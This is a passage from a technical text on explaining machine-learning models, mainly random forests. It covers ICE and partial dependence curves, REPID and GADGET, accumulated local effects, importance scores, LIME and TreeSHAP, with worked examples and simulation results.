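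Goldstein and colleagues also trained a forest on the Boston housing data and looked at the age of the homes in each district. The PD curve was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. The centred ICE curves spread apart until they differed by as much as 14% of the range of house values. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested that they diverged because predicted values tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall in those with smaller ones.

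A forest's ICE curves are never perfectly parallel, even if the data contain no interaction, so Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test. The analyst fits an additive model, adds its shuffled residuals back to its predictions to create new responses, and trains the original type of model on them. Doing this 19 times gives 19 ICE plots for data without the interaction. If a viewer can pick the real plot out of the 20, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. Goldstein and colleagues applied the test to a trial that compared cognitive therapy with an antidepressant in 156 patients. The PD of treatment was flat, but individual predictions shifted by up to three points on a depression scale in either direction, and the real plot was easy to identify. The evidence of an interaction was much weaker for the acidity of white wines.

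### Splitting the data into regions

ICE curves reveal when a predictor interacts with others, but finding which ones by colouring the curves by each candidate in turn is tedious. REPID (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) automates the search by growing a small decision tree on the curves.

1. Centre each ICE curve by subtracting its own mean.
2. At every grid value, add up the squared distances between the curves and their average. The total over the grid measures how much the shapes differ.
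3. Try every cut on every other predictor, and keep the one that leaves the smallest total within the two groups.
4. Split each group again until the improvement becomes small, then draw one PD curve per group.

In the example with x3, the first cut would be at x3 = 0. The PD curve for x2 would have slope 5 in one region and −5 in the other, with no spread left in either.

In a test on a forest of 500 trees, trained on data in which the slope of x2 depended strongly on x3 and weakly on x1, REPID's first cut, on x3, removed 83.5% of the spread. Cuts on x1 removed another 14%. A more realistic test used a forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. The overall PD curve for age falls until about 20 and then levels off. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. Among men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between infancy and the twenties,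 whereas it is high at every age for women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare. These regions removed 64% of the spread, so the regional curves still average over noticeably different passengers.

REPID finds separate regions for each predictor, so a reader studying five predictors may face five different partitions. GADGET, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, adds up the spread for several predictors and looks for cuts that reduce the total. It also works with accumulated local effects and SHAP values. In both methods the analyst decides when to stop splitting, and more regions make the curves more faithful but the explanation longer.

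Correlation between predictors can mislead these methods. Herbinger and colleagues prove that correlation between the predictor of interest and the others does not affect REPID's splitting criterion, but the proof takes the prediction function as given. A forest's extrapolation errors can distort the ICE curves of some rows but not others, which REPID would treat as an interaction. The later paper therefore lists extrapolation among REPID's limitations.

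### Averaging over rows that cannot exist

To compute the PD of tenure at 25 years, the analyst gives everybody 25 years of tenure, including the 20-year-old. Such unrealistic rows are also common in the running example. We call a value of X1 plausible for a row if it lies within two standard deviations of the value predicted from X2. X1 = 0 is then plausible for 67% of the rows, but X1 = 2 is plausible for only 10%, so the other 90% of the predictions averaged at X1 = 2 are extrapolations.

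This does not distort the curve for f itself, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. Hooker and Mentch prove that for any linear regression, the slope of a feature's PD and ICE curves is its coefficient, however correlated the features are. A forest has no such formula to extend into regions without data.

In the simulation with ten predictors, the forest's PD curve for X1 was flatter than the true line near the ends of the range. The flattening was weaker when X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.9 than when they were independent. This weaker flattening makes comparisons between predictors less reliable. X3 has the same coefficient as X1 but is independent of the other predictors, so its curve keeps the full flattening, and a reader would wrongly conclude that X1 has the stronger effect.

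In their two-predictor simulation, where X2 is only a proxy for X1, the forest's ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where the data supported them. Elsewhere the curves could differ greatly from it, and they made X2 look more influential than it is. Part of this discrepancy comes from the fitted function, not from an error in PD. If the forest in effect computes 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, both PD curves correctly have a slope of 0.5.

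Simulations by Heiß and colleagues indicate how large the errors can be for tree-based models. The true function was x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, and the two predictors had a correlation of 0.9. With 1,250 rows, the PD curve of x1 had a mean squared error of about 0.3 for well-tuned boosted trees and less than 0.01 for a spline model with pairwise interactions. With 10,000 rows, the error for the boosted trees was still about 0.18. Unlike the trees, the spline model could extrapolate the true function into the corners of the predictor space that had no data.

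Extrapolation is sometimes accurate. Goldstein and colleagues trained a forest on data from y = 10·x1² plus a step of 1 at x2 = 0, with no rows in which both predictors were positive. In that empty quadrant, the forest's ICE curves still rose roughly in proportion to x1², as the formula requires. But the data could not confirm those predictions, and the same curves would have been wrong if the predictors had interacted in that quadrant.

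An audit of the fitted forest can legitimately use its predictions for unusual combinations of predictor values. But Liu and colleagues point out that when predictors are dependent, the data cannot determine the partial dependence of the true function without further assumptions about that function's form.

### Marking the supported part of each curve

An analyst can show which parts of the ICE curves are supported by data. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the row's actual value. In their wine example, the dots showed that an upturn in the curves for low-alcohol wines lay entirely in a range without data. Hooker and Mentch draw each curve solid over plausible values and dashed elsewhere. In the running example, the curve for a row with X2 = 1 would be solid for X1 from about 0.03 to 1.77. With real data, the analyst has to estimate this range, for instance by predicting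 X1 from the other predictors and checking the spread of the residuals.

Averaging only the solid parts of the curves mixes the effect of X1 with that of X2, because the average covers different rows at each value of X1. At X1 = 0, the rows with solid curves average 0 for X2, and the average of f is 0. At X1 = 1, the rows with solid curves average about 0.82 for X2, so the average of f is about 1.82. The average therefore rises by about 1.82 between these two points, although every individual curve rises by only 1. The same averaging can make an irrelevant predictor appear to have an effect. If y depends only on X1, a perfect model's ICE curves for X2 are all flat, but the average of their solid parts rises by about 0.82 between X2 = 0 and X2 = 1.

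Marking therefore helps people judge individual curves but does not correct the average curve. Hooker and Mentch suggest fitting an additive model to the data or to the forest's predictions, and plotting its terms. Accumulated local effects avoid the problem by averaging changes in the prediction rather than the prediction itself.

### Two predictors at once

PD works the same way for a pair of predictors. The analyst overwrites both columns with every combination of grid values and plots the average predictions as a heat map or contour lines. A 20 by 20 grid requires 400 passes through the table. In the map of x2 and x3 for Goldstein and colleagues' example, the average prediction rises with x2 on one side of x3 = 0 and falls on the other, a pattern that neither single-predictor curve shows.

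If the two predictors don't interact, the surface is the sum of their single PD curves, up to a constant. The squared H-statistic measures the departure from this sum as the share of the surface's variance that the two curves leave unexplained, after all are centred at zero. In the example, both single curves are flat and the squared statistic is 1. Adding 5·x2 to the function makes the slope 10 or 0 instead of 5 or −5. The interaction is as strong as before, but the squared statistic drops to 0.5 because the added main effect increases the total variance. Herbinger and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where shrinking a main effect raised the statistic. The H-statistic is therefore a poor basis for ranking interactions by strength.

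Correlation is easier to handle in a map than in a single curve when the correlated predictors are on the map's two axes. The analyst can plot the training rows on top of the surface and ignore areas without any. In the running example, the rows would form a narrow band along the diagonal of the map for X1 and X2. The map does not show whether the plotted predictors also depend on a third.

### Class probabilities

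For a classification forest, PD averages the predicted probability of a class, and each class has its own curve. The curves add up to 1 at every grid value, so one curve is enough when there are two classes.

A PD of 0.6 at age 5 in the Titanic forest would mean that the predicted chance of survival averages 60% if every passenger's age is changed to 5 while their sex, class and fare stay the same. This is different from the share of five-year-olds who actually survived. The same forest would give a higher curve for a table of only first-class passengers, because the average depends on the mix of passengers.

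Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, which flattens the ICE curves near those limits. Suppose a predictor adds 1 to the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) of every case. A case at 50% rises to 73%, but a case at 2% rises only to about 5%. On the probability scale, these curves suggest an interaction that does not exist on the log-odds scale. Probabilities suit decisions about costs or the expected number of cases, while log-odds are better for comparing effects between people at low and high risk. A forest can predict a probability of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite, so the analyst has to move such values slightly away from 0 or 1 before converting them.

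Goldstein and colleagues plotted the curves in log-odds for a forest that predicted diabetes in 332 Pima Indians from seven measurements. The PD curve rose with upper-arm skin fold thickness, as they expected, because a thick skin fold is a sign of obesity. But many people with thick skin folds had flat individual curves, while others had curves that rose much more than the average. The highest curves belonged mainly to younger people, for whom the strong effect of a thick skin fold was an extrapolation.

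## Accumulated local effects

The partial dependence (PD) at 25 years of tenure is the average predicted wage when every worker's tenure is set to 25 years, including that of 20-year-olds. An analyst could avoid such impossible rows by averaging only over workers who have about 25 years of tenure. Apley and Zhu call the curve of these averages across tenure values a *marginal plot*. It needs little extrapolation, but workers with long tenure are also older than average, so the curve combines the effect of tenure with that of age.

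In the running example, f = X1 + X2 + 0.5·X3, the marginal plot of X1 has a slope of 1.9, because it includes the accompanying rise in X2. A predictor can have a sloping marginal plot without appearing in the function at all. If f were X1 + 0.5·X3, the marginal plot of X2 would still have a slope of 0.9. Apley and Zhu compare this to omitted variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a predictor and credits its effect to a correlated one. The marginal plot correctly shows how average predictions differ between groups of rows, but it doesn't isolate one predictor. (Some software, including the R package gbm, confusingly uses the name "marginal plot" for PD.)

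Apley and Zhu instead propose accumulated local effects (ALE). ALE also uses only the rows near each value, but it averages changes in the prediction rather than the predictions themselves.

### From small changes to a curve

For a smooth function, the ALE of X1 at x is

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest value of X1 up to x. The derivative ∂f/∂x1 is the rate at which the prediction changes when only x1 moves. The formula averages this rate over the rows where X1 = z, adds up the averages for all z up to x, and subtracts a constant so that the curve has mean zero. In the running example the derivative is 1 in every row, so the ALE curve has a slope of 1, the same as PD. The correlation affects which rows enter each average, but they all contribute the same number.

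With a fitted model and a table of data, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Divide the range of the predictor into K intervals, usually at quantiles, so that each interval holds the same number of rows.
2. For every row in an interval, predict twice, once with the predictor at the interval's lower edge and once at its upper edge. Leave the other columns alone and subtract the lower-edge prediction from the upper-edge one.
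3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to each edge.
5. Subtract the curve's mean over the rows.

This takes two predictions per row, regardless of the number of intervals. Subtracting one from the other in step 2 removes the contribution of correlated predictors. In the running example, X2 and 0.5·X3 appear in both predictions for a row and cancel, leaving only the width of the interval.

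A small example of the arithmetic uses f = x1·x2, four rows in which both predictors equal 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and interval edges at 0, 2 and 4.

| Row (x1, x2) | Interval | At lower edge | At upper edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 to 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 2 to 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| (4, 4) | 2 to 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

The average differences are 3 and 7, so the curve for x1 is 0, 3 and 10 at the three edges. To centre the curve, we assign each row the curve's value at the upper edge of its interval and subtract the mean of these values, (3 + 3 + 10 + 10)/4 = 6.5. The centred curve is −6.5, −3.5 and 3.5.

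PD multiplies each value of x1 by the average x2 of 2.5, which gives 0, 5 and 10 before centring. This requires evaluating f at combinations such as (4, 1) and (0, 4). ALE changes x1 by at most 2 in any row. The ALE curve rises slowly at first and then more steeply because rows with a low x1 also have a low x2, so changing x1 has less effect on f in those rows.

### A tree trained near a diagonal line

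Apley and Zhu tested the curves on 200 rows scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. The predictors ran from about 0 to 1, with random shifts of standard deviation 0.05, and the response was exactly X1 + X2². They grew a large regression tree and pruned it to 100 leaves, roughly the best size according to cross-validation.

The ALE curves were close to the true straight line for X1 and the true parabola for X2. The PD curve of X1 was far too high around X1 = 0.2 because it averaged in predictions from the corner with low X1 and high X2, where there were no rows and the tree's predictions were much too high. In the opposite corner, with high X1 and low X2, the predictions were too low, which pulled the PD curve of X2 down at low values. The marginal plots of the two predictors nearly coincided because each combined the effects of both predictors.

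This was a single tree, and averaging over a forest would reduce some of its errors. It wouldn't remove the problem, because the leaves of a forest's trees also extend from the data into the empty corners. Neural networks can have the same problem. When Apley and Zhu added noise to the response and trained a neural network on each of 50 new samples, ALE was close to the truth every time, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

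### ALE and PD under interaction

The function in that test has no interactions, so PD and ALE have the same correct answer and any difference between them is error. The two also agree, up to a constant, when the predictor of interest is independent of all the others. When the predictor is correlated with another predictor and also interacts with it, PD and ALE measure different quantities, so they differ even if the function is known exactly.

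The PD, ALE and marginal plots for x1 differ when f = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 and both predictors are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The average of x1·x2 over all rows is zero at any fixed x1, so the centred PD curve is x1. The slope of f in x1 is 1 + x2, which averages 1 + 0.9z among rows with x1 = z. Integrating this average and centring gives the ALE curve, x1 + 0.45·(x1² − 1). The marginal plot also includes the direct effect of x2, so its centred curve is x1 + 1.305·(x1² − 1).

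| Centred value at | PD | ALE | Marginal plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = −2 | −2 | −0.65 | 1.915 |
| x1 = 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.305 |
| x1 = 2 | 2 | 3.35 | 5.915 |

At x1 = −2, the PD curve has a slope of 1, while the ALE curve has a slope of −0.8. Rows with X1 near −2 have an average X2 of −1.8, and in those rows a small increase in x1 lowers the prediction. PD has a positive slope there because it also includes rows with a high X2, which almost never occurs with such a low X1.

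Apley and Zhu discuss the simpler case f = x1·x2 with correlation ρ. The PD of x1 is flat at zero, and its ALE is ρ·(x1² − 1)/2. They suggest the parabola may be more revealing when the correlation is strong and positive, because the effect of x1 is then positive for most rows with a high x1 and negative for most rows with a low one. However, if f is a product of one function of x1 and another of the remaining predictors, PD recovers the shape of the first function even under dependence (unless the other function averages zero), while ALE is guaranteed to do so only under independence. They call the debate "largely academic" because nobody should interpret a single-predictor curve alone when interactions are strong.

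PD and ALE define a predictor's effect differently, which complicates comparisons on real data. Apley and Zhu trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from 11 predictors. Its PD curve for "feeling temperature" kept rising past 40 °C, while the ALE curve peaked at about 26 °C and then fell, which they consider much closer to common sense. They attribute the difference to extrapolation, which is plausible because few hot hours occur in winter months, but interactions could also explain part of it. If heat puts people off cycling mainly in summer, even an exact model would give different PD and ALE curves.

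### Reading the curve over a long distance

One objection to ALE is that it does not hold the other predictors fixed over the whole range of the curve, since each stretch describes different rows. In the example with x1·x2, every ICE curve is a straight line with slope 1 + x2, so none has the ALE curve's parabolic shape. The ALE curve rises by 3.8 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2. A typical row at X1 = 0 has X2 = 0, and raising its x1 to 2 with x2 unchanged would raise the prediction by only 2.

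Apley and Zhu warn against reading the curve as the result of moving one predictor across its range while holding another fixed. They consider this reading wrong even for a function without interactions, and also for PD, because such a move leaves the region where the data support any prediction. They defend the method by arguing that its basic result is the set of average changes within the intervals, each of which needs little extrapolation. Adding these changes up is a convenient way to show them in one picture, and if the predictor has no interactions, the sum is also exactly the right curve.

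The defence works for the slope at any one place, but it does not give a meaning to the height difference between two distant points when there are interactions, and the plot does not show whether there are any. A reader can say that among workers with about ten years of tenure, one more year raises the predicted wage by a certain amount, but can say that twenty more years would raise it by the height difference only if the function is additive. The spread of the differences within each interval is a useful check, since the differences are all equal when the predictor has no interactions. *Dataset* (2024), an overview of explanation methods, lists the lack of a companion plot like the ICE curves as a disadvantage of ALE, but an analyst can plot this spread below the curve.

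### Pairs of predictors

Second-order ALE applies the same idea to two predictors at once. The analyst cuts both ranges into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. For a cell that runs from a to b in x1 and from c to d in x2, each row in it contributes

[f(b, d) − f(a, d)] − [f(b, c) − f(a, c)],

with its other predictors unchanged. This is the amount by which the effect of x1 changes as x2 moves from c to d. It is zero in every cell of the running example, and for f = x1·x2 it equals (b − a)·(d − c). The procedure averages these quantities within cells, accumulates them in both directions, and subtracts the single-predictor effects that the sum still contains.

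The resulting map shows only the interaction, whereas a PD map includes the main effects. In the bicycle data, the interaction between hour and weather ranged from about −50 to +60 rentals, almost as wide as the main effect of weather. Bad weather reduced rentals most during rush hours. Apley and Zhu warn that this map can be misread. With the main effects added back, rentals fall with worse weather at every hour, but the interaction term alone rises around midnight as the weather gets worse, which could suggest that people prefer cycling in the rain at night. A map that includes the main effects is easier to read but shows the strength of the interaction less clearly.

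Correlated predictors leave many cells empty. In the four-row example, two of the four cells contain no rows, but the accumulation requires a value for each. Apley and Zhu's R package, ALEPlot, fills an empty cell with a weighted average from the nearest occupied ones and can mark it in black. They show that the value chosen for an empty cell outside the outline of the data does not affect the map within that outline. Gaps inside the outline are more of a concern because the values used to fill them do affect the map there.

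### Jumps, intervals and categories in a forest

A forest's prediction is flat between cut points and jumps at them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the integral formula would give a flat line. The differences between interval edges avoid this problem because they include every jump inside the interval. Apley and Zhu prove that for functions with finitely many jumps, and under mild conditions on the data, the curve converges as the intervals narrow. For a forest, the limit at x is the sum of the average jumps at all cut points up to x, where each average is taken over the rows at that cut.

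One example tree predicts −2 when X1 and X2 are both negative, 2 when both are positive, and 0 otherwise. Its prediction rises by 2 as X1 crosses 0, whatever the value of X2, so the centred ALE steps from −1 to 1, as plain PD does.

*Dataset* describes ALE as unstable across different intervals, with no perfect way to choose how many to use. Wide intervals bring back extrapolation, especially at the ends of the range. In the running example with 1,000 rows and ten quantile intervals, the top interval runs from about 1.3 to the largest X1, around 3.2. For a row with X1 = 1.3 and X2 = 1.2, ALE then uses a prediction at X1 = 3.2, almost five standard deviations above what its X2 implies. Heiß and colleagues dropped the first and last grid points from their comparisons to avoid such edge effects.

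Narrow intervals hold few rows, so each average is noisy, and the noise accumulates along the curve. With a smooth function, narrowing the intervals also shrinks the differences in prediction across them, which roughly offsets the noise from having fewer rows. A forest's predictions change in jumps that do not shrink, so its curve can get noisier as the number of intervals grows. Apley and Zhu used 100 intervals for the bicycle data, which left about 174 rows in each. For a table of 1,000 rows, 20 intervals would be a more sensible start, and redrawing the curve with 10 and 40 shows how much its shape depends on the number of intervals.

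Some newer versions of ALE address the interval problem but do not suit forests. *DALE* (2022) replaces the difference between edges with the derivative at each row's actual position. Because it does not move rows to the interval edges, even wide intervals cause no extrapolation, and the analyst can change the intervals without computing new predictions. *RHALE* (2023) builds on this to choose interval widths automatically. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) presents RHALE as a remedy for quantile intervals, which can make the plotted line represent the data poorly. Both methods require a differentiable model, such as a neural network, and with a forest every derivative they used would be zero.

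ALE takes differences between neighbouring values, but an unordered categorical predictor such as region has no natural neighbours. Alphabetical order could place a region of large rural houses next to one of small city flats, and switching rows between them would require extrapolation. ALEPlot therefore orders categories by similarity. For every pair of categories, it measures how much the distribution of each other predictor differs between them and adds up these distances. It then uses multidimensional scaling to arrange the categories in a line so that similar ones end up close together. The order can affect the result only if the predictor interacts with others, in which case a steady rise from left to right partly reflects how the software sorted the categories.

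### Errors in estimated curves

Heiß and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of how accurately PD and ALE curves can be estimated. They split the expected squared error at each point of a curve into parts with different causes:

- *Model bias* comes from systematic errors of the fitted model.
- *Estimation bias* comes from computing the curve on a finite table. For PD it is zero on held-out rows. ALE also has errors from the width of its intervals and from empty ones.
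- *Model variance* is the variation between models trained on different samples.
- *Estimation variance* is the variation between curves for the same model computed on different rows.

The estimation variance of PD is inversely proportional to the number of rows. The variance of ALE depends on the number of rows per interval, which makes ALE more sensitive to small tables. For both methods, most or all of the variance comes from interactions in the fitted model. Without interactions, all centred ICE curves coincide and all differences within an interval are equal, so the choice of rows hardly matters.

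Their simulations covered boosted trees and spline models but not forests, and one of the three used the function x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 from above. They compared each curve with its own truth, PD with the PD of the true function and ALE with its ALE, so the results do not depend on which quantity is preferable. With 1,250 rows and tuned models, the mean squared errors for x1 were:

| Model | Curve | Training rows | Validation rows | Cross-validation |
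|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | PD | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| Boosted trees | ALE | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Spline model | PD | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Spline model | ALE | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

For boosted trees, ALE computed on training rows had about one-seventeenth of PD's error. Nearly all of PD's error was bias (squared bias was 0.289 of the 0.301 on validation rows). The trees made the same errors in the empty corners every time, so neither retraining nor averaging over more rows would have helped much. For the spline model, which could extrapolate this function, both curves were accurate, though ALE was less accurate than PD on validation rows.

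ALE lost its advantage when the trees overfitted and the dataset was small. With deliberately overfitted boosted trees and curves computed on validation rows, the error for x2 was 0.60 for ALE and 0.39 for PD. In another simulation, all predictors were independent, so both curves had the same target. With overfitted trees and curves computed on training rows, the variance was 1.02 for ALE and 0.09 for PD. With tuned trees, the variances were much closer, at 0.034 for ALE and 0.022 for PD. When predictors are independent, there is no extrapolation for ALE to prevent, and PD is the steadier choice.

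Reusing training rows caused negligible bias, so the number of rows mattered more in choosing between training and validation rows. Setting aside 20% of 1,250 rows gives a validation set of 250, or two to three rows for each of roughly 100 intervals, which explains why the error of ALE tripled on validation rows.

Cross-validation was a good alternative. Heiß and colleagues trained five models, each on four fifths of the data, computed each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves. For overfitted trees in the simulation with independent predictors, this cut the variance of the PD curve from 0.086 to 0.046. However, the averaged curve describes five models, and an auditor usually has to explain only the model in use.

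It is unclear how far this carries over to forests. Like boosted trees, the trees in a forest predict a constant within each leaf, which biases PD when features are correlated, so ALE should have a similar advantage. Cross-validation probably reduces variance less for a forest, which already averages hundreds of trees. The case for using training rows is the least secure, because fully grown trees nearly reproduce their training responses, while the tuned boosted trees did not. An analyst with enough spare rows can draw the curve on both training and held-out rows, using the same wide intervals, and compare the shapes.

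### Importance scores from ALE

A flat ALE curve indicates a predictor with little effect, so the variance of the centred curve can serve as an importance score. In the running example, this score is 1 for X1, 1 for X2 and 0.25 for X3, at any correlation. These values are half the permutation scores and so give the same ranking, whereas conditional permutation would rank X3 first. Zhu and Apley propose this variance as a main-effect score. Because it misses interactions that average out, they add a total score that keeps the differences for individual rows separate instead of averaging them.

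In the four-row example, the differences were 2 and 4 in the lower interval and 6 and 8 in the upper one. Joining the smaller difference from each interval gives the path 0, 2, 8, and joining the larger ones gives 0, 4, 12. The average of the two paths is the ALE curve 0, 3, 10. The total score is the variance over all rows and paths, after shifting the paths so that they meet at a point near the middle of the range. Here it is 12.75, compared with 12.25 for the ALE curve alone. The total score is never lower than the main-effect score, and the two are equal only if the predictor has no interactions.

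Joining differences by size works poorly with forests because random jumps make the differences within an interval unequal even without a real interaction. A path that joins the smallest differences then drifts far from one that joins the largest. To prevent this, Zhu and Apley connect rows that are similar in their other predictors. Their algorithm splits the rows of all intervals at once, at the median of whichever predictor best separates large differences from small ones, and repeats this until each group contains one row per interval. Each group forms a path, and much of the noise cancels along it.

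The test of the scores used 10,000 rows with four predictors. X2 and X3 had a correlation of 0.9, X1 interacted with X2, and X4 had no influence. The three main effects and the interaction all had the same variance, so X1 and X2 should tie for first, ahead of X3. The table shows the square roots of the random forest's scores next to the values derived from the true function.

| Predictor | True total score | Similar rows joined | Differences joined by size | True permutation score | Permutation |
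|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.17 | 2.31 | 2.29 |
| X2 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| X3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| X4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.15 |

The paths through similar rows came close to the true values. Permutation importance wrongly placed X3 above X2. It was computed on the training rows, which is a poor choice for a forest, but the out-of-bag version did no better and gave almost all the importance to X1. Permutation importance ranked the variables correctly for a neural network with the same cross-validated R² as the forest, about 0.97. Extrapolation probably explains the forest's wrong ranking, since the forest predicted much less accurately outside the data than the network did. This is one simulated data set, though, and the method's inventors chose it.

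A gap between a predictor's main-effect and total ALE scores can also reveal an interaction. For a neural network trained on the bicycle data, the working-day indicator had a main-effect score of only 0.09 but a total score of 0.56, the second highest of ten predictors. It interacted with the hour, because the rush-hour peaks disappear on days off.

ALE scores do not correct for masking. If only X1 influences the response but the forest in effect computes 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, both predictors score 0.25. These scores describe the forest accurately, but they misleadingly suggest that X2 influences the response.

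Borgonovo and colleagues built two other indices from the same differences, with weaker results. One is half the average squared difference across an interval. Its size depends on the grid because it does not add up the differences. For a predictor spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a slope of 1, it is 0.005 with ten equal intervals and 0.00005 with a hundred. In the simulation with ten predictors, of which only X1 and X2 were correlated, its values and ranking were both far from the true ones.

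Their other index divides each difference by the width of its interval before squaring, which gives an average squared slope. It scored X1 and X2 the same as X3, X4 and X5, which have the same coefficients but are independent. Borgonovo and colleagues used conditional importance as the truth, so they expected X1 and X2 to score much lower. By Zhu and Apley's standard, equal scores are correct. A separate problem with forests is that the score keeps growing as the grid gets finer. A jump of size s inside an interval of width 1/K counts as a slope of s·K, and averaging the squares over K intervals gives s²·K.

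## Explaining one prediction

When a bank's forest predicts that a loan applicant will probably default, global explanations are of little use to that applicant. The permutation importance of income describes errors across all applicants, and PD and ALE curves describe averages, so they don't show whether this applicant's income raised or lowered the predicted risk. The applicant may want to know what the forest would have predicted for a higher income, or why the predicted risk is above average, and these questions need different methods.

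### A single ICE curve

The applicant's own ICE curve shows what the forest would predict if only their income changed. For example, the predicted risk might be 30% at the actual income of 28,000 and 18% at 35,000. Both predictions are for this applicant, with no averaging over other people. The difference doesn't mean that a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay. If an income of 90,000 doesn't fit the applicant's age and job, that end of the curve is extrapolation. The curve also moves in steps, so a small raise may not change the predicted risk.

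Changing one predictor at a time can miss all the reasons for a prediction. Suppose the forest predicts default whenever income is low or debts are high, and the applicant has both problems. Raising the income alone or paying off the debts alone doesn't change the prediction, so both ICE curves are flat, but doing both would reverse it.

### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the forest near one case with a simple model.

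1. Generate artificial rows by drawing new values for the predictors.
2. Get the forest's prediction for each row.
3. Give each row a weight that shrinks with its distance from the case. The *width* sets how fast it shrinks.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression to the predictions and report its coefficients.

Fitting a line around the case works well for a smooth function, which is nearly straight close up, but a forest's prediction is flat close up. Suppose the prediction jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and is constant elsewhere, and the case is at x = 0.4. A line fitted to evenly spread points has a slope of 0 if the neighbourhood reaches less than 0.1 to either side, about 2.8 if it reaches 0.2, and about 0.74 if it reaches 1. None of these is the "true" local slope, because a step function has none. The slope doesn't mean much until the neighbourhood covers several steps, and by then it describes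 a region more than the individual case.

Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, saw this dependence when they applied LIME to a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1 all the coefficients were zero, and changing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the predictors. Besides the forest's steps, another cause is probably the way LIME's standard version for tables replaces each predictor with a yes/no column that records whether a value falls in the same bin as the case. At a width of 0.1, a row that differs in even one bin gets almost no weight, so the weighted rows have too little variation for the regression to estimate the predictors' effects.

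The default width has the opposite problem. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives it as the square root of 0.75 times the number of predictors. With ten predictors, an artificial row that differs from the case in all ten bins still gets about half the weight of a row that matches in all ten, so the explanation is hardly local. The same paper proves that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of artificial rows grows. Adding rows therefore reduces the random variation between runs, but it doesn't help choose the width.

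### Dividing a prediction by the Shapley formula

SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from the average. They come from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. Here the predictors are the team, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the predictors in the set S are known. With M predictors, the share of predictor j is

φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

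where |S| is the number of predictors in S. In other words, reveal the predictors one at a time, record how much the expected prediction changes when j's turn comes, and average over all possible orders.

Suppose the average predicted wage is 35,000. It is 38,000 if only a worker's age is known, 37,000 if only the tenure is known, and 41,000 if both are. Age adds 3,000 when it comes first and 4,000 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 3,500. Tenure adds 2,000 or 3,000, so its value is 2,500. The two values sum to 6,000, the gap between this prediction and the average:

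prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) list this sum as one of three requirements and state that only the Shapley formula meets all three. The second is that a predictor gets a share of zero if it never changes v. The third is that if the model changes so that a predictor adds at least as much to every set as before, that predictor's share must not fall.

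*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) contrasts SHAP values with LIME using the example of a driver's predicted crash risk. SHAP values divide the difference between this risk and the average over all drivers among the features, while LIME explains the difference between this risk and the average over similar drivers.

A SHAP value also doesn't measure how the prediction would change if that one feature were withheld or changed. In the wage example, withholding the worker's tenure when the age is known lowers the expected wage by 3,000, not 2,500. In the loan example, both ICE curves were flat, yet income and debts each get a positive SHAP value because either one alone is enough to cause a default prediction.

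### TreeSHAP

With M predictors there are 2^M sets, more than a million for 20 predictors. An older shortcut for trees considers the predictors in only one order. It follows the case down the tree and credits the predictor used at each cut with the change in the mean response. Suppose a tree predicts 1 if two independent yes/no predictors are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, and each is "yes" half the time. For a case with two "yes" values, the mean goes from 0.25 to 0.5 at the first cut and to 1 at the second. The predictor at the top gets 0.25 and the other gets 0.5, although the prediction depends on both in the same way. SHAP values average both orders and give 0.375 to each.

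TreeSHAP, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, computes a tree's SHAP values exactly, without listing all the feature orders they average over. It goes down the tree once, tracking what share of the feature sets of each size would reach each leaf. Since a regression forest averages its trees, its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' values.

The algorithm has two versions, which define v(S) differently. The background version needs a sample of rows. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) cites a recommended size of 100 to 1,000. For each background row, this version replaces the values of the predictors in S with the case's values, and v(S) is the average prediction for the resulting rows. The path version needs no background data. At a cut on a predictor outside S, it follows both branches, as in the tree shortcut for partial dependence.

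The path version therefore has the same flaw as that shortcut. The earlier tree predicts 2 when X1 and X2 are both positive, −2 when both are negative and 0 otherwise, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.9. When X1 = X2 = 1, the variables should get equal shares of the prediction of 2, as they do in the background version. The path version instead gives 1.36 to whichever variable the tree cuts on first and 0.64 to the other.

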